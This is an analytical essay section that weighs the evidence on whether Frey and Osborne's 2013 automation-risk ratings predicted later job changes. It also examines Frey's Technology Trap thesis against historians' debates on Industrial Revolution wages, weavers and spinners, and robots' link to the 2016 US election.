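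Coelli and Borland concluded that the ratings added nothing to the older categories as a guide to employment, but their figures are less decisive. The margin of error around the gap of −2.69 runs from about −8 to +3, so the rating could still matter as much within categories as it seemed to matter overall. They also ran the test over the eight years from 2010, the year of the job descriptions and employment figures that Frey and Osborne had used. The gap was then −7.05 points with the rating alone and +1.90 with the categories added, and the margins of error were even wider.

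One of Coelli and Borland's results supports Frey and Osborne's theory better than it supports the ratings. They divided the jobs into thirds by how much perception and manipulation each job requires. Employment grew by 6.3 points less in the third requiring the least than in the middle third, as expected if dexterity protects workers from machines. But it grew no faster in the third requiring the most than in the middle third. The model's tendency to give high ratings to jobs that require dexterity may therefore have made it somewhat less accurate.

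ITIF extended the comparison to the end of 2021, using more than 600 occupations, and found that those with higher ratings tended to have weaker employment growth. The correlation was 0.26, which means the ratings explained about 7 per cent of the variation in growth. A correlation of that size across 600 occupations is very unlikely to be due to chance. ITIF presented this result as part of the case against Frey and Osborne, although it is modest evidence that the ratings are related to growth. But ITIF did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the routine and manual categories, and the ratings failed Coelli and Borland's test when this was done.

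ITIF's examples make the ratings look worse than the correlation does. ITIF described insurance underwriters as the occupation at highest risk, and their number grew by 16.4 per cent, while the number of recreational therapists, the safest occupation, fell by 8.9 per cent. But Frey and Osborne's appendix ranks telemarketers as most at risk, and their number halved between 2008 and 2018.

### Eleven occupations that writers named as threatened

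The figure for telemarketers comes from a study by Handel that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published in 2022. Handel listed the occupations that widely cited works on automation gave as examples of jobs under threat from AI and robots, then looked up what had happened to those occupations. He did not use the 2013 ratings.

Earlier computers had left eleven of the occupations largely untouched, so any decline in them would suggest that newer technology was the cause. The BLS tracks ten, including truck drivers, translators, janitors and fast-food workers. Together they grew by 13.9 per cent between 2008 and 2018, compared with 6.6 per cent for all jobs. The American Medical Association counts the eleventh, radiologists. The number whose main work was patient care rose from 28,444 in 2000 to 37,068 in 2019, although Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had said in 2016 that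 their job prospects over the next five to ten years were poor.

The 13.9 per cent depends heavily on two occupations. Fast-food workers and the labourers who move freight and stock gained almost 1.6 million jobs between them. The other eight occupations grew by about 3.4 per cent, roughly half the rate for all jobs. The number of surgeons fell by 30 per cent, though robots were probably not the cause, and the number of translators grew by 49 per cent.

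Handel also followed 17 occupations that older computing had already affected, such as cashiers, loan officers and travel ticket agents. These grew by only 2.7 per cent, and nine of them shrank. This fits Coelli and Borland's finding that employment was weakest in routine office and sales work.

The study is indirect evidence about Frey and Osborne, because at least five of its ten occupations (surgeons, translators, financial advisers, janitors and maids) were not among those they had rated as high risk. Handel also treated the 47 per cent as a forecast of job losses by 2030, and showed how unusual such losses would be. Only 81 of the 669 occupations he could follow from 1999 to 2018 declined by more than 45 per cent, and the jobs they lost made up 3.8 per cent of all jobs in 1999. That is strong evidence against expecting half of all jobs to disappear within twenty years.

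Handel's figures do bear on another of Frey and Osborne's arguments, that official employment projections lag behind technology. The BLS had projected that total employment in the occupations on his full list would grow by 7.8 per cent between 2008 and 2018, and it grew by 7.5 per cent. But the projections for individual occupations were often very inaccurate. For example, the BLS expected the number of computer programmers to fall by 3 per cent, and it fell by 41 per cent.

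### Twenty-one countries from 2012 to 2019

Georgieff and Milanez, at the OECD, found the widest gap in employment growth between risky and safe occupations. They compared 38 broad occupational groups across 21 countries, ranking them by the share of jobs at high risk. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by an average of 6 per cent in the riskier half and 18 per cent in the safer half. Six groups shrank, including clerical support, sales, and metal and machinery workers, and all six had been at high risk at the start.

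Georgieff and Milanez used the OECD's risk estimates, not the 2013 ratings. Nedelkoska and Quintini had built those estimates from the Oxford group's 70 labels, so the result lends some indirect support to the labels as a way of ranking occupations. But the averages give every occupational group the same weight, which puts total growth across the 21 countries at 12 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent when weighted by employment. Unlike Coelli and Borland's comparison, this one also did not hold routine work constant.

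There are large exceptions here too. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, with half their jobs in the high-risk category, yet they were the second-fastest-growing group, after computing professionals.

Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth, even after the researchers allowed for differences in wealth, taxes and labour market policy. Employment also grew no more slowly in countries that added more industrial robots. The OECD suggested that the productivity effect may have made up for the jobs that automation destroyed. Its figures are consistent with this, but a comparison of some twenty countries, many of them recovering from the financial crisis, cannot establish it.

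The average time workers had spent with their employer also fell more in occupations at higher risk of automation. After adjusting for age, the fall over the seven years was about one month larger for every ten percentage points of additional risk. This effect is small, and it would not show up in a count of jobs.

### Job losses that employment totals can hide

An occupation can grow while many of the people in it lose their jobs, if employers replace them with others who have different skills. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, therefore looked at unemployment instead of employment. They collected each US state's monthly unemployment insurance records for 2010 to 2020, which show the last occupation of people receiving benefits. They used these records to estimate the risk of unemployment for each occupation in each state and month.

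On its own, the 2013 rating explained 0.1 per cent of the variation in that risk. Arntz and colleagues' measure, derived from the 2013 ratings and workers' own descriptions of their jobs, explained 10.7 per cent, the most of any single measure. It may have done better partly because it uses personal characteristics such as education and income, which affect a person's chance of unemployment whether or not a machine can do the job.

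Frank and colleagues explained much more of the variation by combining the measures. A model with the occupations' skill requirements and education levels, the state and the time of year explained 57.9 per cent of it. Adding all the automation and AI measures raised this to 76.2 per cent. They took the increase as a sign that technology has a substantial influence and that each measure captures a different part of it. They may be right, but a combination of many occupational scores can also pick up differences between occupations that are unrelated to automation or AI.

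They also measured how much the skills required within an occupation changed over time, and these did change more in occupations with higher 2013 ratings. This fits the view that machines take over some of a job's tasks and leave the worker with the others.

### The Chicago Fed's comparison, 2019 to 2024

The most recent test is *Rethinking Automation Risk* (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Broady, Dunson and Barr. They compared the 2013 ratings with a newer measure, the "AI applicability score", which researchers led by Kiran Tomlinson derived from 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2024. An occupation scores high if people successfully use Copilot for its activities and those uses cover much of the work. Broady and colleagues tracked employment and wages from 2019 because the official classification of occupations changed after 2018.

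Their sample is small. Tomlinson's team had published lists of the 40 occupations with the highest scores and the 40 with the lowest. Broady and colleagues could match 70 of these 80 to a 2013 rating, a tenth of the occupations Frey and Osborne rated. The 70 are also unrepresentative, because all are jobs where Copilot is either very useful or almost useless. They include dredge operators and prosthodontists (dentists who fit false teeth) but not cashiers, lawyers, nurses or truck drivers.

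| Risk group in 2013 | Occupations | Mean change in employment | Median change | Occupations that shrank | Mean change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | −3.5% | 21 | +26% |
| Medium | 18 | −6% | −7.5% | 11 | +21% |
| Low | 16 | +8% | +0.5% | 8 | +22% |

The medians are calculated from the paper's rounded figures for individual occupations. The means weight every occupation equally, regardless of size, so a few unusual cases can move them a long way. Employment of fashion and other models, rated 0.98, rose by 131 per cent. Without them, the high-risk mean would be −6 per cent, the same as the medium-risk mean. In the low-risk group, employment of prosthodontists grew by 55 per cent, which raised the group's mean by about three points. The medians are less sensitive to such cases, and the low-risk median is only four points above the high-risk median.

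Weighting the occupations by size would probably change the result again. Broady and colleagues also reported total employment for the occupations with the highest and the lowest AI applicability, and the two totals combined rose by about 2 per cent between 2019 and 2024, whereas the simple average for the 70 rated occupations fell by 1 per cent.

A Chicago Fed slide deck on the same research gives different results: −2.6 per cent for high risk, −6.3 per cent for medium risk and +1.9 per cent for low risk. The low-risk figure is below the paper's +8 per cent because the deck includes three more occupations. One of them, "Surgical Assistants/Physician Assistants", fell by 78.7 per cent, and another, "Database administrators and Architects", fell by 41.7 per cent. Both labels join two job titles, so these falls probably come from comparing different categories in 2019 and 2024. Leaving them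 out was sensible, but because three occupations can move the average by six points, neither version is good evidence of how much faster low-risk work grew.

Wages rose by more than a fifth in all three groups, and most in the high-risk one. Broady and colleagues suggested that the workers who remained in shrinking occupations may have been more experienced, or that employers had to pay more to fill unpleasant jobs. The high-risk group also includes models, an occupation whose recorded wages more than doubled. Without them, the group's increase is 23 per cent, close to the others. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and US consumer prices rose by a little over a fifth in the same years, so average real pay rose only slightly.

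Employment in the occupations with the highest AI applicability scores rose by 4 per cent, from about 8.3 million to 8.6 million, while in those with the lowest scores it fell by about 1 per cent. This is the opposite of what simple replacement would suggest. Broady and colleagues thought that generative AI might have complemented workers more than it replaced them, but the timing gives little support for this. Employment in the high-scoring occupations grew fastest, by 5.7 per cent, in the 2022 figures, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic, and ChatGPT came out only in November of that year. Growth slowed in 2023, and employment fell slightly in 2024.

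Some occupations score high on both measures, among them telemarketers, switchboard operators and proofreaders. With models again left out, the 14 high-risk occupations with high AI applicability lost an average of 11 per cent of their jobs, while the 21 with low applicability lost 3 per cent. Both groups are small, the comparison was made after the event, and telemarketing was in steep decline long before generative AI.

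Broady and colleagues called their evidence descriptive and said it did not prove that automation or AI had caused any of the changes. They also warned policymakers against treating such scores as a forecast of job losses.

### What else changed employment

The pandemic is the most obvious complication for any comparison that runs past 2019. Much of the work in the Chicago Fed's low-applicability occupations was manual or done in person, so employment in them fell by 9.5 per cent in 2020, and it had still not fully recovered in 2024. ITIF's figures end in 2021, when the recovery was incomplete. Coelli and Borland's test avoids the pandemic and uses a far larger sample, which are good reasons to give it more weight than the later ones.

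Trade and regulation also affect employment. The BLS attributes the decline in computer programming jobs mostly to employers moving the work abroad, and the decline in telemarketing jobs mostly to "do not call" registers and caller ID. Telemarketers had the highest rating of all and lost half their jobs in ten years, which would otherwise be the ratings' best success.

Rising demand can hide the effects of automation on employment, just as other forces can cause job losses that look like the result of automation. Warehouses bought more robots in the years to 2018, but online shopping grew so quickly that the number of labourers moving freight and stock rose by 27.5 per cent, although the BLS had projected a slight fall. If online shopping stops growing while the robots improve, those jobs could decline.

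A shrinking supply of workers for high-risk jobs may also explain part of the gap in employment growth. These jobs tend to employ people with little education, whose share of the working-age population fell by four percentage points between 2012 and 2019 in the countries the OECD studied. Their employment rate did not fall relative to that of other groups, which is what one would expect if supply and demand had shrunk together.

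The ratings are at most weakly related to employment growth, and much of that relationship disappears after accounting for routine work. None of these tests compares employers who adopted a machine with similar employers who did not, so none can isolate the effect of automation.

That result may still change. Frey and Osborne gave a time frame of "perhaps a decade or two", which runs to 2033, and technology can take that long to eliminate most of the jobs in an occupation. Personal computers began to spread through offices in the early 1980s, yet the United States still had 271,000 typists and word processors in 1999. By 2018 it had 53,000. A study that ended five or ten years after the first office computers arrived would have missed most of that decline.

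The Chicago Fed's figures for 2024 appear to be the latest that anyone has compared with the 2013 ratings. Later comparisons will be harder to interpret, because the ratings combine job descriptions from 2010 with a judgement of 2013 technology. If writers and authors, rated 0.038, lose work to generative AI before 2033, the ratings will have been wrong about that occupation. But the ratings will look right about cashiers even if they lose their work to a technology that the Oxford group never considered.

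## What does Frey conclude from the Industrial Revolution, and do historians agree?

Frey concludes that machines that take over people's work can leave those people worse off for the rest of their lives, even if their grandchildren gain. He also concludes that such machines spread only where the people who lose out are too weak to stop them. Historians agree that mechanisation ruined Britain's hand-loom weavers but disagree about how British workers as a whole fared. Some newer national figures suggest that factory owners gained less at workers' expense than Frey wrote.

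### The argument of *The Technology Trap*

Frey makes the argument at length in *The Technology Trap* (2019). Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, had published a shorter version a year earlier, together with a study of the 2016 American election. The argument has four premises:

1. Some technologies replace labour and others enable it. A labour-replacing technology, such as the automatic lift, makes a job and its skills redundant. A labour-enabling technology, such as the typewriter, makes people more productive in their existing tasks or creates new jobs for them.
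2. Replacement hurts particular people, often for decades. Workers live off their skills, so a machine that makes a skill worthless takes away most of what its owner has. The better jobs that follow may go to other people, or come too late.
3. People who stand to lose in this way resist, through petitions, riots or votes.
4. Whether the machines spread depends on who holds political power.

A society can therefore stay poor because people who would lose from labour-replacing machines, or rulers who fear their unrest, keep blocking the machines. Frey calls this the technology trap. He thinks rich countries escaped it in the Industrial Revolution but could fall back into it because today's workers, unlike those of 1811, can vote.

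### Who could stop a machine

In 1589 William Lee invented the stocking frame, a knitting machine, and asked Elizabeth I for a patent. She refused, saying the machine would bring her poor subjects "ruin by depriving them of employment". Frey and Osborne, who told the story in 2013, thought the Queen was probably voicing the fears of the hosiers' guild, an association of artisans that controlled the craft in a particular town. Its members had spent years learning skills that Lee's machine would have made obsolete, and they opposed it so strongly that he left the country.

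For centuries, most European rulers sided with the guilds. As late as the early nineteenth century, Francis I of Austria blocked new factories in Vienna and banned imports of new technology, according to a review of the book from FEPS (2020), a centre-left European think tank. According to *Book review*, a long 2019 blog post, Frey argues that most of the early inventions of the Industrial Revolution, apart from the steam engine, had been technically possible a century or two before, and that the guilds' political power had held them back. Historians dispute how harmful guilds were. S. R. Epstein, whom Frey and Osborne cited, argued that guilds were important in passing technical knowledge between generations. Frey and Osborne pointed out that guilds could have done that and still blocked inventions.

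Britain's guilds had lost most of their influence by 1688, when the Glorious Revolution established Parliament's supremacy over the Crown. Property owners dominated Parliament. Machines did not threaten the value of their assets, and some owners profited from exporting manufactured goods. In 1769 Parliament made destroying machinery punishable by death. After riots in Lancashire in 1779, a resolution argued that wrecking the machines would only move them to another country and harm British trade.

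British workers resisted as hard as anyone. Sawyers burned down a mechanised sawmill at Limehouse in 1768. The Luddites broke machines between 1811 and 1816, partly in protest at Parliament's repeal of a 1551 law against the gig mill, a machine for finishing woollen cloth. With a gig mill, one man and two boys could do the work of eighteen men and six boys. The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's forces in Spain and Portugal in 1808. In the "Captain Swing" riots of the early 1830s, farm labourers attacked threshing machines, which had taken away their winter work. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found that riots were about 50 per cent more likely in places that had adopted the machines, which is good evidence that people were resisting the technology itself and not just poverty.

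Frey's political explanation fits this history well, but it is hard to separate from other explanations of why Britain mechanised first. Britain was competing with foreign powers, and its rulers feared that holding back industry would weaken them. Employers may also have had more to gain from machines because British labour was expensive. Frey returned to this longer history in *How Progress Ends*.

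### Why resistance faded, and why Frey expects it back

Factory work eventually made ordinary people richer. Assembling a Ford Model T took about twelve hours of labour in 1913 and an hour and a half a year later. But people bought so many more cars and other manufactured goods that factories needed ever more operators, whose work became more valuable as firms installed more machinery. Telephone operators, railway telegraphers and dockworkers still lost their jobs to machines in the twentieth century, but most workers could move into better-paid jobs as manufacturing grew and people stayed longer at school. Frey argues that workers accepted technology in this period because they could expect to gain from it.

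He thinks computers ended that arrangement by taking over the routine jobs that had supported the middle class. Frey and colleagues cite figures showing that US productivity grew by 64.9 per cent from 1979 to 2013, while hourly pay for the lower-earning 80 per cent of workers grew by only 8.2 per cent. Labour's share of national income, which goes to workers rather than to owners of capital or land, fell to about six percentage points below its average for the first four post-war decades. They compared labour's share and real wages in America after 1980 with those in Britain after 1780, and described the paths over the first four decades as almost identical.

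### Engels' pause

The British half of that comparison comes from the economic historian Robert Allen. His *Engels' pause* (2009) compares output per worker in Britain with real wages, or wages adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen named the period of stagnant wages after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, about when the period was ending. The rate of profit roughly doubled during that period, from about 10 per cent a year to more than 20.

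Both numbers for 1780 to 1840 are open to dispute. Nicholas Crafts replied directly to Frey's use of them in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020). The 46 per cent was based on growth estimates that Crafts himself had made with Knick Harley, but he calculated that the correct figure by Allen's method was 39 per cent. Newer national accounts, which Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published in 2015, give 38 per cent.

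Estimates of wage growth vary much more. Allen's figure of 12 per cent came from Charles Feinstein, who combined earnings records with a cost-of-living index. The rise is 18 per cent with Allen's own index. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf put it at 35 per cent, and Gregory Clark at 46.5 per cent.

| Britain, 1780–1840 | Estimate | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | Crafts and Harley, as Allen used them | 46% |
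| | Crafts and Harley, as Crafts corrected them | 39% |
| | Broadberry and colleagues | 38% |
| Real wages | Feinstein | 12% |
| | Feinstein's earnings with Allen's living costs | 18% |
| | Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| | Clark | 46.5% |

If Clark is right, there was no pause, because wages grew faster than output. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson were also optimistic, estimating in 1983 that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Allen examined Clark's wage and output figures and found neither convincing. Crafts also saw no good reason to prefer the wage data of Clark, or of Humphries and Weisdorf, although higher wages would have helped his case against Frey.

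Frey and colleagues side with the pessimists and point to evidence that does not depend on a price index. British men were shorter in 1850 than in 1760, and the average person ate fewer calories in 1850 than in 1800. Working hours rose by about 20 per cent between 1760 and 1830, so if earnings rose by less than that, workers earned less per hour. The decline in height counts against the view that life was getting much better, but it is ambiguous evidence about wages, because crowded and unsanitary towns could have stunted children whatever their parents earned.

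Frey used to read the evidence more optimistically. In 2013 he and Osborne wrote that the gains from industrialisation "gradually benefited a growing share of the labour force". They said that unskilled factory workers had largely benefited from mechanisation, and mentioned Clark's argument that unskilled workers had gained most of all. They cited Allen's paper as contradictory evidence and Feinstein's work as evidence that real wages grew. Five years later, Frey and colleagues cited the same work by Feinstein as evidence that wages stagnated, and wrote that the first three generations had seen no benefit. The main sources had hardly changed in between. Feinstein's series supports either description because it shows wages rising very slowly. The later reading fits the length of the period better, because a 12 per cent rise over sixty years is about 0.2 per cent a year.

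### Did the owners of capital gain at workers' expense?

Frey describes a period in which profits surged while labour's share of national income fell. Crafts's strongest criticism concerns this claim. Labour's share can be written as:

labour's share = (w/p) ÷ (Y/L)

Here w is the average money wage, p is the price of what the country produces, Y is real output and L is the number of workers. The term w/p is the *real product wage*. The usual real wage instead divides w by the price of what workers buy. British workers bought mostly food and housing, but the country produced a great deal of cotton cloth, which was becoming much cheaper.

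Suppose money wages and food prices stay the same while the average price of the country's output falls by 20 per cent. Workers can buy no more than before, but the product wage has risen by 25 per cent (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). If output per worker has also risen by 25 per cent, labour's share has not changed. Workers have gained nothing from their higher productivity, but their employers have not taken a larger share of income. Much of the benefit has gone to the people who buy the cheaper cloth, including foreigners.

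Crafts argued that something like this happened. Over the first four decades of the nineteenth century, the price of British exports relative to imports fell by more than 40 per cent. He estimated that output per worker rose by 38 per cent, real wages by 21 per cent and real product wages by 44 per cent from 1780 to 1840. His estimates of labour's share therefore differ greatly from Allen's.

| Labour's share of national income | 1770 | 1800 | 1820 | 1840 | 1860 |
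|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 56.5% | 55.8% | 48.3% | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| Crafts | 61.0% | 55.8% | 59.0% | 59.2% | 60.2% |
| Clark | 58.4% | 57.7% | 60.9% | 64.5% | 65.1% |

Crafts took Allen's figure for 1800 as his starting point, so the two necessarily agree for that year. Crafts estimated that profits rose from 17.2 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31.3 per cent in 1860, but that landowners' share fell by almost exactly as much. He called this a redistribution from the old rich to the new rich.

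Allen had anticipated the objection about prices. He checked his result using the money value of wages and output, which avoids the choice of price index, and still found that labour's share fell from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. But he relied on older estimates of national income, which Broadberry and colleagues have since improved, so Crafts has the better data. Crafts's result weakens Frey's parallel with the United States, where labour's share did fall after 1980, but it does not undermine the finding that British living standards rose more slowly than productivity for half a century.

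### Weavers and spinners

Frey's evidence is much stronger on whether machines hurt the particular people they replaced, which national averages cannot show. Even Crafts described the effect of mechanisation on some workers as "devastating".

Hand-loom weavers prospered at first. Allen, in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, explains that factory spinning made yarn cheap from the 1780s, which greatly increased demand for weavers. According to Crafts, their number rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, and their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. As the power loom spread, pay fell back to 75 pence by 1830, and by 1850 only 43,000 weavers were left. In Northamptonshire, where factory competition had destroyed the local worsted industry, many former weavers became farm labourers. They earned far less than weavers had before the trade collapsed, and local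 farms could not employ them all.

The spinning machines that enriched the weavers had already replaced a much larger group, the hand-spinners. In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article, Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people, nearly all of them women, spun yarn by hand in Britain in 1770. They made up 8 per cent of the population. Between 1760 and 1830, output per spinner increased more than a hundredfold. In 1851 factory spinning employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

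No one collected unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider used written accounts of where women could find work. Around 1770 the travel writer Arthur Young found women spinning in more than half of the places for which he gave information. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief asked parishes about women's work. Of the 1,563 that replied, 34 per cent said that women had little or only irregular work, and 14 per cent said they had none. Schneider also compared the places that appear in both sources. Only one had little or irregular work for women in Young's account, but half did by the 1830s, when none mentioned spinning.

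Population growth could also have made work scarce in the countryside, and these sources don't show how much of the unemployment came from machines. But several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it. Schneider presents his findings as a reply to economic historians such as Joel Mokyr, who doubt that technology has ever caused large-scale, lasting unemployment. He thinks scholars overlooked the case because the workers were women, whose work was often part-time and left few records.

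Historians also disagree about how much these women earned. Allen holds that British labour was expensive compared with capital and energy, and that spinners' rising wages gave inventors a reason to mechanise. Humphries and Schneider (2019) challenged this in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, where they compiled the first long-run series of spinners' wages and found them low even by the standards of women's work. In *Spinning their wheels*, Allen replied that their records give a spinner's earnings but not her hours, so they cannot establish whether her hourly pay was low or high. Humphries and Schneider (2020) answered in *Losing the thread* that Allen misunderstood how spinners worked and had equally weak evidence for his own figures.

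Allen's point about hours matters more for why people invented the machines than for what happened to the spinners, because a family lost whatever income spinning had brought in, however many hours it took. If Humphries and Schneider are right, high wages are a less convincing explanation of why spinning machines appeared first in Britain, and other explanations, including Frey's political one, must account for more.

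### What held wages down?

Allen and Frey agree that wages stagnated but explain it somewhat differently. In Allen's model, new technology raises the demand for capital, which is scarce at first, so profits rise. Capitalists invest part of these profits, and after some decades there is enough capital for wages to rise with productivity. The model uses a single index of technical progress, so it does not distinguish machines that replace workers from machines that help them, yet it reproduces both the stagnation and the recovery. Frey also credits changes in the machines, which by the middle of the century were larger and needed more skilled operators. If Allen's model is right, wages could have recovered without those changes.

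Some historians blame stagnant real wages on events that had little to do with machines. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars raised food prices, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept them high until 1846. Allen replies that his model fits the history without these events, so they may have been incidental. This reply is weak because two different explanations can fit the same sixty years.

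Crafts also takes population growth into account. The population grew by about 0.36 per cent a year before 1770 and by 1.13 per cent a year over the next fifty years. In earlier periods, growth that fast would have pushed wages down, because more people had to live off the same land. From the historical relationship between population and wages, Crafts calculated that real wages should have fallen by about 25 per cent by 1820. They rose by 12 per cent instead, so he regards the period as a modest success. On this view, ordinary workers would have been poorer without the machines.

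He also doubts that there was enough new technology before 1830 to hold down wages across the country. Steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4 per cent of workers. A few machines could still destroy many jobs, as happened in hand-spinning, but most workers were in trades that had barely changed.

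Several reviewers of Frey's book thought he gave technology too much credit and too much blame. By the 1830s children, often working for little or no pay, made up half the workforce in textile factories. A reviewer in City Journal, the magazine of an American free-market think tank, argued that adult workers suffered because employers could hire children instead, and that adults would have shared in the gains if factories had had to employ them. FEPS made a related point from the left, noting that Frey quotes Humphries on how manufacturers preferred inventions that let them do without skilled artisans. It also asked whether it was a coincidence that workers' lives improved once Parliament restricted child labour. Frey supplies much of the evidence for this view. He calls the children "the robots of the Industrial Revolution", and suggests that the Factory Acts of the 1830s may have made child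 labour expensive enough to speed up the adoption of steam.

The same disagreement applies to recent decades. City Journal argues that offshore factories and unskilled immigrants, not robots, are the modern equivalent of child labour. FEPS lists deregulation, shrinking trade unions and the growth of finance as causes. Frey acknowledges that labour market institutions and globalisation matter, but treats technology as the main cause.

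### Can anyone tell the two kinds of technology apart in advance?

City Journal's reviewer mainly objects that every enabling technology also replaces someone. If two people make five widgets a day each and a new tool lets one of them make ten, the other is no longer needed. The gig mill and Ford's assembly line both cut the labour needed for a product by a factor of about eight, yet Frey classes the gig mill as labour-replacing and the assembly line as labour-enabling. The reviewer concludes that Frey infers the type of technology from what happened to wages, classing it as replacing if they fell and enabling if they rose.

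In *The Technology Trap*, a review in The National Interest, the journalist John Judis uses farming as a counterexample to Frey's account. According to some estimates, the share of American workers on farms fell from 64 per cent in 1850 to 18.3 per cent in 1929, largely because of reapers, tractors and other machinery. Much of this replacement happened during what Frey calls the age of enabling technology, and wages rose.

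Part of the objection can be answered, because anyone could have seen when they were invented that an automatic lift needs no operator and a typewriter does. Economists similarly distinguish the displacement of workers from the creation of new tasks. But nobody could have predicted a machine's effect on employment from the machine alone, because that effect depends on demand. According to *Book review*, Frey accepts this, since he allows that an enabling technology becomes a replacing one once customers have as much of the product as they want. The reviewer replied that the distinction then has little predictive power.

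Mechanised spinning replaced the spinners and enriched the weavers, so it belongs in both of Frey's categories, depending on whose work one considers. His terms are much more useful for describing what a machine did to a particular group of workers than for forecasting what the next one will do to wages in general.

### Robots and the 2016 election

To find out whether displaced workers still turn to politics, Frey and colleagues studied the 2016 American presidential election. They asked whether Donald Trump improved more on Mitt Romney's 2012 vote in places where industry had adopted more robots.

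Nobody counts robots by county, so they estimated each area's exposure from its industries:

exposure = Σ (share of local jobs in industry i) × (national increase in robots per 1,000 workers in industry i)

The increase in robots is measured from 2011 to 2015. If a tenth of an area's jobs are in an industry that added 15 robots per 1,000 workers, and the other industries added none, the area's exposure is 0.1 × 15, or 1.5. They calculated exposure for 722 local labour markets and compared it with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote in 3,108 counties.

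Each additional unit of exposure to robots was associated with a gain of 2.0 percentage points for Trump. Areas with many robots also differ in other ways, such as having fewer graduates. When Frey and colleagues controlled for demography, unemployment, manufacturing, Chinese imports, offshoring and routine jobs, the gain was 1.2 points. When they compared only counties within the same state, the gain was 0.5 points.

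A recent local misfortune could have affected both an area's industries and its votes. To reduce this risk, they repeated the calculation using each area's mix of industries in 1980, which events after 2010 cannot have influenced. This raised the within-state estimate to 1.3 points. They also replaced the American increase in robots with the increase in ten European countries. With the full set of controls, this gave an estimate of 6.8 points, but the margin of error was wide enough to include zero because European robot adoption hardly predicted exposure once they compared areas within a state.

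Frey and colleagues then used the 1.3 figure to estimate what the vote margins in states would have been if exposure had risen less. The table gives Trump's lead over Hillary Clinton in percentage points, with a minus sign where Clinton would have won.

| | Actual result | Exposure 10% lower | 75% lower | 95% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22 | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
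| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Electoral votes, Trump–Clinton | 306–232 | 290–248 | 280–258 | 260–278 |

They concluded that Clinton would have won the election if exposure to robots had not increased, but urged readers to treat the exercise with care. The result depends on a tiny margin in Pennsylvania, which Clinton needs to win the presidency. In this scenario she takes the state by 0.01 points, or several hundred votes out of some six million. If the true effect were only a few per cent smaller than the estimated 1.3, Trump would keep Pennsylvania and the presidency, and the margin of error runs from about 0.6 to 2.1. With the simpler within-state estimate of 0.5, only Michigan switches to Clinton.

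Another problem is that the 1980 data do not rule out an effect from Barack Obama's rescue of the car industry. That industry uses more robots than any other, and many areas that made cars in 1980 still do. Obama had campaigned on the rescue in 2012, so Democrats may have lost votes in those areas in 2016 simply because they had done unusually well there four years earlier. The calculation also assumes that nothing else about the economy or the campaign would have differed without the robots.

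Judis called the claim about the election overdrawn, though he found Frey's account of discontent in the Midwest astute. The association between robots and the swing to Trump is reasonably well supported, but it is evidence of discontent and not yet of a technology trap, because Trump barely mentioned technology and did not promise to restrict it. Polls are more direct evidence of whether people want such restrictions. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 58 per cent of Americans said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can give to machines, even if they are better and cheaper.

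### How far does one precedent go?

Frey has many examples, from several centuries and countries, of guilds and rulers who blocked machines, but essentially only one completed case of a whole economy's workers waiting decades to benefit. *Book review* counted two earlier industrial revolutions, and wages stagnated in only one of them. A third could follow either path or neither, since machines might keep replacing labour without wages later catching up.

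The same reviewer also noted political changes that make a revival of the trap less likely: guilds and unions are weaker than the old guilds were, governments worry more about foreign competition, and people know how much richer technology has made them. But universal suffrage makes a revival more likely, and the reviewer saw no way to tell whether it would outweigh the other changes.

A 2023 working paper by Schneider and Vipond defends relying on a single case. They argue that only history can reveal the long-term effects of technical change, and that the first Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent on a large enough scale. That is a good reason to study it, but one case cannot show how often such changes turn out badly. Schneider himself says that most new technologies have caused far less disruption than the spinning machines, although he and Jonathan Jayes have found other cases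 of long-term unemployment. The British case refutes the idea that displaced workers always find new work quickly, but it is not enough to predict that the next group will wait seventy years.

### What Frey would do for displaced workers

Frey does not want governments to stop the machines. He wants them to limit the losses, so that workers have less reason to demand a halt. His proposals, as the reviews list them, fall mostly under helping people to move, to retrain and to bear a fall in pay:

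- vouchers for relocation, looser zoning rules so that more people can afford to live where the jobs are, and high-speed rail
- fewer licensing requirements and other barriers to changing occupation
- reform of education, with more investment in early childhood
- tax credits for households on low incomes
- wage insurance for people who lose their jobs to machines.

Wage insurance, the least familiar of these, pays people part of the difference when they have to take a worse-paid job. Frey's example is a truck driver in the Midwest who becomes a janitor and whose annual pay drops from $41,340 to $24,190. If the insurance covered half the loss, it would pay the driver $8,575 a year. Unlike unemployment benefit, it gives people a reason to accept the new job. *Book review* is favourable to the idea for individuals but raises the concern that a government scheme would add another complication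 to an already inefficient welfare system.

Another reason Frey opposes a universal basic income is the value of work. He quotes his Oxford colleague Ian Goldin, who argues that people get meaning, status, skills and friendships from their jobs as well as money. Judis agreed, and thought Frey's proposals made sense but were "by no means novel".

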